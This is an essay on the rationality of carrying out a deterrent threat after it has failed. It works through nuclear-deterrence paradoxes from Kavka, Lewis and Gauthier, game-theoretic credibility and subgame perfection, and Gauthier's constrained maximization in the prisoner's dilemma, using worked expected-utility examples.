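# Whether it is rational to carry out a deterrent threat after it has failed

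## A threat worth making but not worth carrying out

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by giving them reason to expect that they will suffer for it. Governments do this when they threaten to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and insurance companies do it when they threaten to take a dispute to court. The person who makes a threat loses little as long as it works. If it fails, they have to decide whether to carry it out when the harm they hoped to prevent has already happened. Retaliating cannot undo that harm and may well leave them worse off.

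If it was rational to make the threat, is it rational to carry it out? Strategists and philosophers came to this question through nuclear weapons. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, traces it to a 1950s position that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that a serious threat of massive retaliation could be entirely rational if it was probably both necessary and sufficient to prevent an attack. Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, developed these claims into a set of explicit paradoxes. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, and the philosopher David Gauthier then gave opposite answers about whether retaliation would be rational.

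An act is rational, in the narrow sense used here, if it is a good way to serve the agent's aims given her beliefs, whatever one thinks of those aims.

### The terms

To threaten someone is to tell him, in words or by conduct, that one will harm him if he acts in a certain way. A threat is sincere if the threatener intends to carry it out should it be ignored, and otherwise it is a bluff. A sincere threatener therefore has a conditional intention, which is an intention to do something if a certain condition comes about. Kavka calls a conditional intention a "deterrent intention" when someone holds it in order to prevent the condition, and he points out that such intentions are strange. People ordinarily intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. Someone with a deterrent intention wants the effect that her intending will have on another person, and if it has that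 effect, she never has occasion to act. She can have excellent reasons for wanting to have the intention and no desire to do what she intends.

The standard way to compare acts with uncertain results is by their expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 4 (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10), so she should take it. Utilities need not be selfish, since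 an agent who cares about strangers counts harm to them as a loss.

### The example

A defender fears an attack. She values no attack at 0, an unanswered attack at −100, and an attack followed by her retaliation at −110. Retaliating is 10 worse for her, perhaps because fallout would reach her own territory or because people she has no wish to harm would die. The chance of an attack is 0.5 if she makes no threat and 0.05 if she makes a sincere one.

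| Her choice | Chance of attack | Value to her if it comes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| Sincere threat | 0.05 | −110 | −5.5 |

The threat is better by 44.5, so she makes it, knowing there is still a one in twenty chance of attack. If the attack comes, the probabilities that favoured the threat no longer matter, because the attack is now certain. She can refrain, which is worth −100, or retaliate, which is worth −110.

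The defender's preferences are the same in both calculations, and she allowed for the possibility of an attack from the start. The attack also doesn't prove that the threat was a mistake. Lewis imagines someone who, during an epidemic, has locked the whole supply of antitoxin in a safe and lost the combination. He is right to look for a safecracker, although dialling the correct combination, which he doesn't know, would save more lives. The threat was right in the same sense, because it was the best gamble given what the defender knew.

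The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *a* be the loss from an unanswered attack and *c* the extra cost of retaliating. Let *p* be the chance of attack if she makes the threat and *q* the chance if she does not. The threat is then worth −*p*(*a* + *c*) and its absence −*qa*, so the threat pays when

*p*(*a* + *c*) < *qa*.

After an attack, refraining is worth −*a* and retaliating −(*a* + *c*), so refraining is better whenever *c* is above 0. The threat is therefore worth making but not worth carrying out for every value of *c* between 0 and *a*(*q*/*p* − 1). In the example that upper limit is 900, so the defender can gain by threatening a retaliation that would harm her more than eight times as much as the attack. A small deterrent effect can be enough. With *c* at 10, the threat is worth making even if it only lowers the chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.45 (−49.5 against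 −50). If retaliation would harm her as much as the attack, the threat is worth making if it more than halves the chance of attack.

The 0.05 is open to suspicion. In *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, Lee (1985) describes what he calls the rationality paradox. Threatening nuclear retaliation seems rational even though carrying it out would not be, yet it also seems that, in such circumstances, it cannot be rational to threaten what it would be irrational to do. He bases the second claim on credibility, since an attacker who knows that the defender will have no reason to retaliate has no reason to believe her. In the example, the attacker's disbelief would put *p* back at 0.5. The threat would then be worth −55 to a defender who went on to retaliate, which is worse than making no threat. The 0.05 therefore assumes that the defender's intention would govern what she does after an attack,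 and that the attacker can tell.

### What the puzzle presupposes

Most threats do not give rise to the puzzle. Kavka confines it to what he calls special deterrent situations, in which an agent correctly and reasonably believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she will probably need a conditional intention to inflict harm on innocent people.
- This intention would very probably succeed.
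- The harm of the offence and the harm of the sanction are both very great, and the sanction is not much the worse of the two.
- Once the offence had taken place, the moral reasons against the sanction would be decisive.

In the example, a high *q* means the intention is needed, a low *p* means it is likely to succeed, and a positive *c* represents the reasons against retaliating. The comparison of harms fits less well, because it leaves out cases in which retaliation would be far worse than the attack but the threat is effective enough to be worth making. Kavka's later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), replaces it with a requirement that the probabilities and harms together substantially favour having the intention, which is close to the inequality above.

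Lewis approaches the matter from the other side and lists what has to be absent. Some of his exclusions remove independent reasons against forming the intention, and the rest remove independent reasons in favour of retaliating. Applied to the example, they come to this:

- Bluffing fails, because a bluff that frightened the attacker as much as a sincere threat would be worth −5 instead of −5.5, and the defender would have no need to intend anything.
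- No machine retaliates on her behalf, because with an automatic device she never faces the later choice.
- The attacker's fear does not come from her possible rage or loss of control, because such a fear could deter him without any intention on her part.
- No milder means would do as well, because she would then have no reason to threaten.
- Having the intention carries no large cost of its own, because a cost above 44.5, through accidents or soured relations, would make the threat a bad bargain from the start.
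- Retaliating earns her no reputation, because a gain of more than 10 in later disputes would make it the better choice on the spot.
- She takes no satisfaction in revenge, because a strong enough desire for it would likewise tip the balance.
- Retaliating brings no later safety, because a better than one-in-ten chance of heading off a further loss of 100 would outweigh its cost.

The exclusion of bluffing does most to limit the number of real cases. Kavka grants that bluffing will generally be promising, and concludes that few actual situations meet his definition. A bluff may fail where the defender lies badly, where a group must decide collectively and so risks leaks, or where a shrewd adversary knows the defender well. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, an early study of how people gain by tying their own hands, the economist Schelling (1956) gives a general reason to expect bluffing to be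 difficult, which is that true things are easier to prove than false ones. Suppose, in the example, that the chance of attack is 0.5 if the attacker sees through a bluff and 0.05 otherwise. The sincere threat is then better if the attacker would see through a bluff more than one time in ninety. If retaliating were as bad for the defender as being attacked, the threshold would be one in nine. The worse retaliation would be for the defender, the better a bluff looks. This supports Kavka's caution about the nuclear case, where retaliation might be very bad for the defender.

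The example excludes reputation because staking one's reputation can work like a precommitment, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Schelling describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he goes higher. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he is telling the truth when he says he will refuse it. Reputation has a similar effect for an insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can because it has future claims to consider and must be seen to carry out such threats. Neither the buyer nor the company has to act against its interests at the time, whereas the defender in the example would.

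Weiner (2023) recounts that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, nuclear strategists solved the problem of credibility with "the threat that leaves something to chance". Leaders might be less than rational, or not fully in control of events, so a confrontation could end in nuclear war even though neither side would rationally choose one. Such a threat deters through the danger of losing control, so it does not resolve the puzzle, which is about a defender who stays in control and has to choose whether to carry out the threat.

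### Three questions

Writers on deterrence have often run together three questions that the example allows one to keep apart:

- Is it rational to form the intention to retaliate?
- Can a rational agent form it?
- Is it rational to act on it after an attack?

MacIntosh (1991) draws similar distinctions in *Retaliation Rationalized* and also asks whether an intention and the intended act must be either both rational or both irrational, and if so, which one's rationality determines the other's.

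Under the stipulations above, expected utility favors forming the intention, at −5.5 against −50 for not forming it. Not everyone accepts this. Kroon mentions Alan Gewirth as a philosopher who comes close to denying that a threat of nuclear retaliation could ever be rational. But most of the dispute is among people who agree that the defender has good reason to want to have the intention.

Kavka argued that the defender cannot intend to retaliate and remain rational. He states the argument for an agent who is both rational and moral, but the part about rationality is as follows. The defender sees that, after an attack, the reasons against retaliating would be conclusive. She may pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. Even if the pledge somehow left her disposed to retaliate, the disposition would not be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to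 rest on the agent's view of the reasons for the act itself. (Kavka later built a separate case, the toxin puzzle, around this difficulty.) In his account, the difficulty arises because a deliberately formed intention belongs to two acts at once. The intention completes the act of forming it and begins the act intended, and one can judge it by the aims that either act serves.

Kavka thinks the defender can change her own values indirectly. She might put herself through a re-education programme that she expects to make her willing to retaliate, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a demanding college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits. Strategists had already considered handing the decision to a machine or to someone eager to punish, and Kavka adds the defender's own future self as another candidate. By remaking herself, the defender takes a risk that she will later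 kill deliberately, as a mild young man does when he joins a violent gang. This is different from deliberately taking a risk of killing, as someone does by driving a sick person to hospital at unsafe speed.

Kroon calls Kavka's position agent-irrationalism, since it implies that anyone who holds the intention to retaliate must be defective in some way. He defends the contrary view, agent-rationalism, which says that a fully rational agent can form the intention and keep it while knowing that she intends something irrational. He and Kavka agree that the retaliation itself would be irrational. Gauthier denied this in 1984, arguing that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, and that one may be rational and the other irrational.

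Suppose a rational agent can intend only what she believes she will have reason to do, and the defender will have no reason to retaliate. Then the defender cannot get the payoff of −5.5 while she remains rational. She must either accept −50 or bluff, and the bluff fails by stipulation. Anyone who thinks she can sincerely make the threat and remain rational must reject one of the two premises.

### The moral puzzle and the puzzle about rationality

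The paradoxes in Kavka's paper are mainly moral. He opposes the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which he finds, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and Sidgwick, among others. He argues that in a special deterrent situation it would be wrong to retaliate but right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention affects other people whether or not the act follows. Those who accept the principle can use it to argue against nuclear deterrence. The Deontologist's Argument, as McMahan calls it in *Deterrence and Deontology*, is that deterrence requires a conditional intention to do something immoral, so it is wrong even if it succeeds. McMahan regards this as probably the most widely accepted moral objection to the policy. He rejects it, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

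The puzzle about rationality has the same structure as the moral one, but concerns whether retaliating serves the defender's aims. Lewis observes that the two puzzles coincide if her aims are morally good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them ineffectively. Several writers think that morality and prudence lead to the same conclusion in the nuclear case. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), holds that striking back after a nuclear attack would not serve even the attacked country's own interest.

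The moral question and the question of rationality can also arise separately. A small country might deter a larger neighbour by being disposed to resist any invasion, even when resisting would be suicidal. Fighting back may not be morally wrong in that case, and the only question is whether it is rational for a country that wants to survive. For a ruler who longs for revenge and cares nothing for the innocent people he would kill, the cost *c* is negative and retaliation serves his aims, so only the moral question is left. Gauthier and Lewis disagree about whether retaliation is rational, so in their dispute the 10 units may stand for anything the defender minds losing.

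### Whether nuclear deterrence is a real case

Lewis thought the puzzle was good fun for philosophers but irrelevant to the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised. After a large attack, he argued, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. The president would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had done its worst, or how many more people would die from disease and economic collapse. He could therefore never know that a counterattack would achieve nothing but vengeance, since it might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired or stop the war. Lewis concluded that if those in charge intended to strike only where striking would be right, it would be right to fulfil that intention, and that it was wrong to form any broader intention because deterrence did not need it.

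The appeal to ignorance does not settle the matter, because the puzzle requires only that refraining be the better gamble, not that the defender know retaliation is useless. In the example, refraining remains the better gamble as long as the chance that retaliation would head off a further loss of 100 is under one in ten. Lewis's conclusion therefore rests largely on what he calls a premise of fact, that the threat of a counterattack meant to be useful is frightening enough to deter. His evidence is that some thirty-five years earlier a far smaller American arsenal had seemed a convincing deterrent and had held off Stalin. Kavka and Kenny objected that every limited threat must still be backed by an intention to answer an all-out attack in kind. Lewis replied that nobody under attack could recognise the attack as all-out.

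Kroon disputes the history, believing that real governments did adopt the policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently or only as a last resort. He concedes that his own assumptions about how safely and how well it worked are "huge and controversial". Kavka left open whether the paradoxes arise in any actual situation. He noted that strategic writers often insist that only a genuine intention to retaliate will deter, and if they are right, the balance of terror might be such a situation. Even if the paradoxes arose in no actual situation, he thought they would still matter, because some widely accepted moral principles would then hold only on the assumption that such situations never arise.

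## Judging each choice when it is made

The standard view in decision theory is that the defender should not retaliate. This act-by-act view holds that a choice is rational only if, when the agent makes it, she expects it to serve her aims from then on at least as well as anything else she could do. After the attack, the defender does better to refrain, even though she threatened to retaliate, was right to make the threat, and meant it.

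MacIntosh (2022) calls this the received theory and contrasts it with Gauthier's. Gauthier allows that an action that does not advance the agent's aim can still be rational if forming the intention to do it leads others to advance that aim.

The act-by-act view doesn't restrict what a defender may value, so one who valued keeping her word at more than 10 could rationally retaliate. But in the example, the −110 already includes everything the defender cares about, so any reason to retaliate would have to come from something other than what retaliating brings about.

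### The case for looking only forward

An agent can affect what will happen but not what has happened. The benefit of the threat was a lower chance of attack, and once the attack has come, the defender cannot recover that benefit by retaliating. She had good reasons to make the threat, but they are equally true whether or not she retaliates, so they cannot favour either option. Only a difference between the options can do that, and the only difference is that retaliating leaves her 10 worse off.

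Critics of American nuclear policy reasoned in the same way. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, describes their case against mutual assured destruction, the policy under which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. They argued that a counterattack could do nothing for American interests once deterrence had failed, and concluded that the threat of one could not deter anyone. That conclusion also requires a premise about what the attacker expects.

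The principle behind the forward-looking argument is separability, which the philosopher Edward McClennen formulated in order to examine it. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains it in terms of plans, where a plan specifies what to choose at every point the agent may reach by following it. Under separability, the rest of a plan is acceptable at a given point only if it would be acceptable as a new plan starting there. Suppose a new leader, who never made the threat, takes over the defender's country an hour after the attack, with the same aims and information. She refrains from retaliating, because refraining gives −100 and retaliating gives −110. Separability requires the leader who made the threat to make the same choice.

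### Working back from the last choice

Backward induction means solving a sequence of choices by settling the last one first. To use it here one needs to know what the attacker wants. The original probabilities fit a defender who doesn't know which of a hundred possible attackers she faces. Fifty of them would attack if they expected no retaliation, and five would attack even if they expected it. A believed threat deters the other forty-five. One of those forty-five might value the outcomes like this:

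| Outcome | Value to the attacker | Value to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 10 | −100 |
| Attack with retaliation | −90 | −110 |

The defender chooses last, and she prefers −100 to −110, so she will not carry out the threat. The attacker knows her values and knows that she chooses act by act, so he expects 10 from attacking and 0 from staying at home, and he attacks. The defender's first choice is whether to make the threat. As Lee's point about credibility implies, all fifty attackers who would strike an undefended country will strike her whatever she says, so the threat gains her nothing.

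This attacker will attack only if he is quite sure that she won't retaliate. If he puts the chance of retaliation at *r*, attacking is worth 10(1 − *r*) − 90*r*, or 10 − 100*r*, to him, so he is deterred once *r* exceeds one in ten. A modest doubt about her rationality would therefore be enough to protect her. Amadae quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis making a similar point about the superpowers, that deterrence by mutual destruction would not work between totally rational people, and that a side that expects retaliation must think its opponent less than rational. But a defender who in fact chooses act by act would then be safe only because the attacker was mistaken about her, and the example rules that out by stipulating that bluffs fail.

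### Equilibria that rest on empty threats

Game theory has a formal version of this reasoning. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only his own. The game in the table has two such equilibria. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender doesn't retaliate. In the other, the attacker stays at home and the defender plans to retaliate if he attacks. He would then lose 90 by attacking, and she loses nothing by planning to retaliate, because he never attacks.

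The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which excludes the second equilibrium. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point on, treated as a game in its own right. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are in equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. After an attack, only the defender's choice remains, and her best choice is not to retaliate. A strategy that includes retaliation therefore fails the test, even if the attacker believes the threat and she never has to carry it out. Selten's test applies separability to every player at every point in the game.

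The political scientist Frank Zagare bases a theory of deterrence on this test. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, he objects that earlier strategists modelled the nuclear standoff as the game of Chicken, in which a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. Peace is not an equilibrium of that game when both sides choose once and at the same time, because each would gain by challenging a side that held back. To explain why the superpowers kept the peace, these strategists had to suppose that leaders were rational when others deterred them but irrational when they threatened mutual destruction. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Credibility and deterrence*, begin by quoting Richard Nixon: "A rational deterrent cannot be based on irrational responses." They also criticise the threat that leaves something to chance, which they argue is consistent with rational choice only because it assumes that a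 disinterested third party carries out the irrational act.

Zagare calls a threat credible if its maker would prefer to carry it out, and capable if the person threatened would rather leave things as they are than suffer it. His *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* (2013) finds that in the simplest game, between one challenger and one defender who know each other's preferences, deterrence works if the threat is both credible and capable and fails otherwise. The defender's threat in the example is capable, since the attacker prefers 0 to −90, but it isn't credible. Zagare and Kilgour avoid the paradox by allowing that some defenders would rather fight than give way. For such a defender the loss from retaliating, *c*, is negative, so their theory explains how she can deter an attack but not how the defender in the example could.

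Zagare also shows that the link between credibility and successful deterrence is less simple in longer games. Suppose the challenger makes a demand, the defender can resist or concede, and the challenger can then fight or back down. If open conflict is the worst outcome for both, the challenger will back down at the end, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees this and makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight. If the challenger would rather fight than back down, deterrence fails. This result does not help the defender in the example, because her attacker has no further choice to make after she retaliates.

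A defender might threaten only a chance of retaliation, so that carrying out her threat would be less bad for her. In *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?*, Brams analyses a game in which each side chooses a probability of striking first and a probability of retaliating. A chance of retaliation just over one in ten would deter the attacker in the table. But after an attack, a one in ten chance of retaliating is worth −101 to the defender and no chance is worth −100, so a rational defender would abandon this smaller threat too.

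The threat would work if the defender had fixed the probability in advance and could not change it. Gauthier holds that a rational defender can deter without such a precommitment. Brams and Kilgour object in *Optimal Deterrence* that threats which are not credible are empty and invite attack, and that his calculation makes sense only if precommitments ensure retaliation. If they are right, the figure of −5.5 applies to a defender who has given up the later choice, and the puzzle about that choice disappears. But their objection assumes that a rational defender would refrain without precommitment, which Gauthier denies. If she would retaliate because she had rationally intended to, her rationality would make the threat credible without precommitment.

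According to Amadae, doubts about credibility also influenced policy. In 1978 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress it was at least conceivable that the United States would not have to carry out its assured-destruction mission if deterrence failed. In 1980 President Carter adopted a strategy of preparing to fight and prevail in a prolonged nuclear war, which gave retaliation a purpose beyond destruction. Amadae says the historian Brian Auten credits this change to what Carter's advisers learned about strategic realities. She thinks it came from treating game theory's account of rationality as the only one, and she rejects that account partly because of its consequences.

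### What looking ahead costs

The defender who works backward from her last choice makes what decision theorists call a sophisticated choice. She predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she will then want to complete. A myopic chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now and drops it when she later prefers something else. McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, takes this distinction from an article by the economist Robert Strotz.

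Suppose someone would most like to go to a party and drink little, would next like to stay at home, and would least like to go and get drunk. Once she is at the party, however, she will prefer to drink. If she is myopic, she goes and gets drunk, whereas if she is sophisticated, she stays at home. Verbeek discusses problems of this form and notes that a third kind of chooser, the resolute one, would go to the party and keep to her plan to drink little.

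The partygoer's trouble comes from a change in her preferences, whereas the defender's preferences stay the same and her trouble comes from an attacker who responds to what he expects her to do. If she is myopic, she makes the threat and fully plans to retaliate, but refrains when the attack comes. An attacker who foresees this ignores the threat. If she is sophisticated, she sees that she will not retaliate and that the attacker knows it, so she does not count the policy of threatening and retaliating among her options and makes no threat. Her expected value is −50 in both cases.

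If she could adopt the policy, her expected payoff would be −5.5. The chance of an attack would be one in twenty, and the attack itself would account for 5 of the expected loss. The other 0.5 is the loss from retaliating multiplied by its probability (10 × 0.05). Because she is unwilling to bear a loss of 10 after an attack, she avoids an expected loss of 0.5 but faces a further 45 in expected losses from attack. A device that retaliated automatically would therefore be worth up to 44.5 to her. The act-by-act view allows her to buy one at that price and requires her to buy one at any lower price, but the example stipulates that none is for sale.

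### Whether a theory of rationality should pay

Critics of the act-by-act view find this result unacceptable because a theory of rationality tells people how to pursue their aims, and here people who follow it do worse by their own aims than people who don't, and can see this in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns. Gauthier and McClennen both argue against standard theories of choice on this ground.

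The defender who chooses act by act does worse in expectation, not just through bad luck. Someone who turns down $1 for a one in ten chance of $100 may well win nothing, but that doesn't show that she chose badly. A thousand defenders who choose act by act would suffer 500 attacks on average and lose 50,000 in all. A thousand who retaliate when attacked, and whose attackers know this, would suffer 50 attacks on average and lose 5,500.

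Supporters of standard theory cannot simply dismiss arguments from success, because, as Verbeek points out, they use such arguments themselves. They argue against circular preferences by imagining an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She would pay a little for each exchange and end up where she started, but with less money. If predictable loss counts against her preferences, a critic can ask why it doesn't count against the act-by-act view.

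The standard reply is that retaliators benefit from their disposition and not from their acts. The second thousand do better because attackers expect them to retaliate and mostly leave them alone. Each of the fifty who are attacked loses 110 by retaliating and would have lost only 100 by refraining. Lewis insists that intending to retaliate and retaliating are separate acts, which leaves room for the same reply. Kavka attributes to Schelling the observation that a deterrer can benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. If ignorance can benefit someone, a disposition is not rational just because it benefits her. A supporter of the act-by-act view can therefore agree that the defender has reason to want to be a retaliator, and add that this is a reason to want to be irrational.

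Neither side considers this exchange decisive. The reply depends on judging the act separately from the disposition, and critics of the act-by-act view deny that this is possible. Nobody can have a settled tendency to retaliate and also be sure to refrain, so they ask how it can be rational to have the disposition but irrational to retaliate. If the answer is that the agent must judge retaliation as though her decision began after the attack, it assumes separability, the principle they reject.

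The argument from success assumes that theories of rational choice can be judged by the benefits of accepting them. The philosopher David Velleman, as Verbeek reports him, thinks that success is a proper standard for choosing acts but not for choosing between theories of rational choice. If choosing a theory were a practical choice, one would need a theory of rational choice to make it, and that is what is in dispute. Velleman therefore thinks that people discover which procedure is rational, as they discover other truths, and that the benefits of accepting a procedure do not show that it is the right one. Verbeek gives the example of a Russian under Stalin, who might have been safer believing everything the Communist Party claimed, although that would not have made the claims true.

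Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. A person can sometimes see that she would be better off with a belief the evidence doesn't support. But he argues that when she acts, she can never see that she would be better off doing what good practical reasoning opposes, since seeing it would give her a reason to do it. Verbeek answers that Gauthier has compared the wrong things. The counterpart of a better life is having more true beliefs, and nobody can recognise a belief as true while also thinking that good reasoning opposes it. Verbeek also doubts Velleman's argument, because the charge of circularity works only against someone who already agrees that accepting a theory of choice is a matter of belief. Someone who accepts theories for their results will say that success is the standard and that nothing further supports it.

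Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure of choice to be rational, but that nobody should regard an act or procedure as rational once she realises it leads to failure. Both sides of the debate can apply this last condition to the defender. Before the attack, she knows that choosing act by act will lower her expected utility by 44.5. After it, she knows that retaliating will lower her utility by 10.

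## Whether a rational intention makes the intended act rational

David Gauthier thought that the calculation the defender makes before the attack settles both of her choices. He argued for this in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, which appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 1984. Applied to the example, his argument has four steps:

1. Forming the intention to retaliate has a higher expected utility for the defender than not forming it (−5.5 against −50).
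2. So it is rational for her to form it.
3. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it in the circumstances one foresaw when forming it.
4. So if the attack comes, it is rational for her to retaliate.

Most writers on deterrence accept the first two steps, so the argument depends on step 3, the inheritance claim that the act gets its rationality from the intention. MacIntosh calls this the Inheritance Principle, a name he takes from the philosopher Mark Vorobej, who took it from Derek Parfit. People usually reason in the opposite direction, from the act to the intention. For example, it makes sense to intend to see a dentist because it makes sense to see one.

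The inheritance claim applies only to circumstances the defender foresaw. She formed her intention expecting to lose 10 by retaliating. Suppose she learns after the attack that she would lose 1,000. Had she known this beforehand, making the threat would have been worth −55 to her, which is worse than making no threat. She would have had no reason to form the intention, so the claim does not imply that acting on it is rational. The attack itself was a foreseen possibility, since she had always given it a chance of one in twenty.

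### Gauthier's grounds for the claim

Gauthier's main argument is about how to count costs. In a passage that Davion (1995) reproduces in *Souci et connexion dans l'éthique de la politique générale*, he complains that people who call deterrence irrational look only at what it costs when it fails. He weighs that cost against the benefits of success, allowing for the probability of each, when he asks whether to form the intention, and then leaves it out when he asks whether to act. In the example, the extra cost of retaliating is 10 and the chance of incurring it is 0.05, so it contributes 0.5 to the expected loss of 5.5. In Gauthier's view, a defender who then refuses to retaliate because of that cost counts it twice.

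MacIntosh replies that the two calculations deal with different situations. Before the attack, the intention might deter the attacker or might lead to retaliation. Afterwards it can no longer deter him, and retaliating would certainly cause harm. Weighing the harm again is not double counting when the probabilities have changed.

Gauthier also infers that retaliation is rational from the benefits of deterrence. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, but it is possible and rational to intend to retaliate, so retaliating must be rational. In another version, the intention deters only if it would probably lead to retaliation, and a free, well-informed agent who stays rational would retaliate only if retaliating were rational.

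MacIntosh thinks these sound like bad arguments, because they seem to infer that something is true from the fact that its truth would be useful, as it would be useful to the defender if retaliating were rational. He then considers the defence that what is rational, unlike what is true, may depend on what serves the agent's aims. If intending to retaliate serves her aims, and can do so only if retaliating is rational, then perhaps retaliating is rational. He replies that the intention can deter as long as it would cause retaliation, even if retaliating is not rational. A defender who would retaliate out of confusion or habit would frighten the attacker just as much.

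These arguments rest on a view about what a rational life is like. According to Gauthier, the fully rational agent considers the largest stretches of her activity that she can, judges policies first, and lets that judgment govern the acts that belong to them, rather than assessing each act from the present moment. He admits that a defender who retaliates after deterrence has failed is not maximizing anything, and is not setting an example or improving her prospects. She retaliates only because the benefit she expected from the policy depended on her being willing to.

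### Constrained maximization

Gauthier developed the theory behind this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), a lecture he gave while writing that book, he distinguishes two kinds of choice. In a parametric choice, the agent may not know her circumstances, but they do not respond to her as a chooser. In a strategic choice they do, because other people choose in light of what they expect her to do.

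Gauthier gives the example of Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, her choice is parametric, and she only has to estimate how likely his father is to need him. If Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, the choice is strategic, because each must choose by guessing what the other expects. Gauthier accepts that rational parametric choice requires maximizing expected utility. But he argues that when maximizers deal strategically with one another, they fall further short of their own aims than some people who do not maximize in every choice.

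The defender's decision to threaten is strategic, but her decision whether to retaliate, considered by itself, is parametric, since the attacker makes no further move. A supporter of the act-by-act view can therefore accept everything Gauthier says about strategic choice and still tell her not to retaliate. To avoid this conclusion, Gauthier has to hold that retaliation is still part of the earlier interaction with the attacker.

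The interaction he studies most closely is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The outcomes have the following values for one of them, where 0 < *u*₁ < *u*₂ < 1.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | *u*₂ | 0 |
| She defects | 1 | *u*₁ |

She does better by defecting, whatever the other person does. The same is true of him, so if they both reason this way, they each get *u*₁ when they could have had *u*₂.

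Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so she defects in this game. A constrained maximizer cooperates if she expects the other person to cooperate and mutual cooperation is better for her than mutual defection. She defects against anyone she expects to defect. She still has her own aims and need not care about the other person's.

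Parfit (2001) reports Gauthier's view that people are too translucent to do best by merely looking like constrained maximizers and defecting when that benefits them. Others judge a translucent person's disposition correctly more often than they would by guessing, but they sometimes make mistakes. A transparent person's disposition is plain to everyone, and an opaque person's is hidden.

The choice between straightforward and constrained maximization is simplest when people are transparent, meaning that others can see their dispositions. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two opposing arguments from Gauthier about this case, one for each disposition. The argument for straightforward maximization is that, whatever the others are going to do, a person who is ready to defect does at least as well as one who is not, and does better against people who cooperate.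 Gauthier rejects it because it treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Constrained maximizers can see that she is ready to defect, so they will not cooperate with her and she loses the chance to exploit them.

### When constraint pays

With translucent people the answer depends on how well they read one another. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate, and assume that otherwise both defect. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she wrongly expects him to cooperate while he reads her correctly, so that he gets 1 and she gets 0. Otherwise both defect. (These are not the *p* and *q* that stood for chances of attack in the defender's inequality.)

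Everyone can count on *u*₁ from mutual defection, so one can work out how much each disposition adds to it or takes away. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r* and then gains *u*₂ − *u*₁ with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximizer, and then she loses *u*₁ with probability *q*. Her expected utility is

*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.

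A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting someone. He meets a constrained maximizer with probability *r* and then gains 1 − *u*₁ with probability *q*. His expected utility is

*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).

The constrained maximizer does better when *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*qu*₁. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/(*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)).

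The left side measures how well constrained maximizers find one another without being exploited by the rest. The first fraction on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Suppose *u*₁ is 1/3, *u*₂ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained. The first fraction is 2 and the second is 1, so constraint has the higher expected value if *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, both dispositions have an expected value of 0.4. If better judgment brings *q* down to 0.1, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward one about 0.37. If *q* is instead 0.3, the constrained maximizer can expect about 0.38 and the straightforward one about 0.43.

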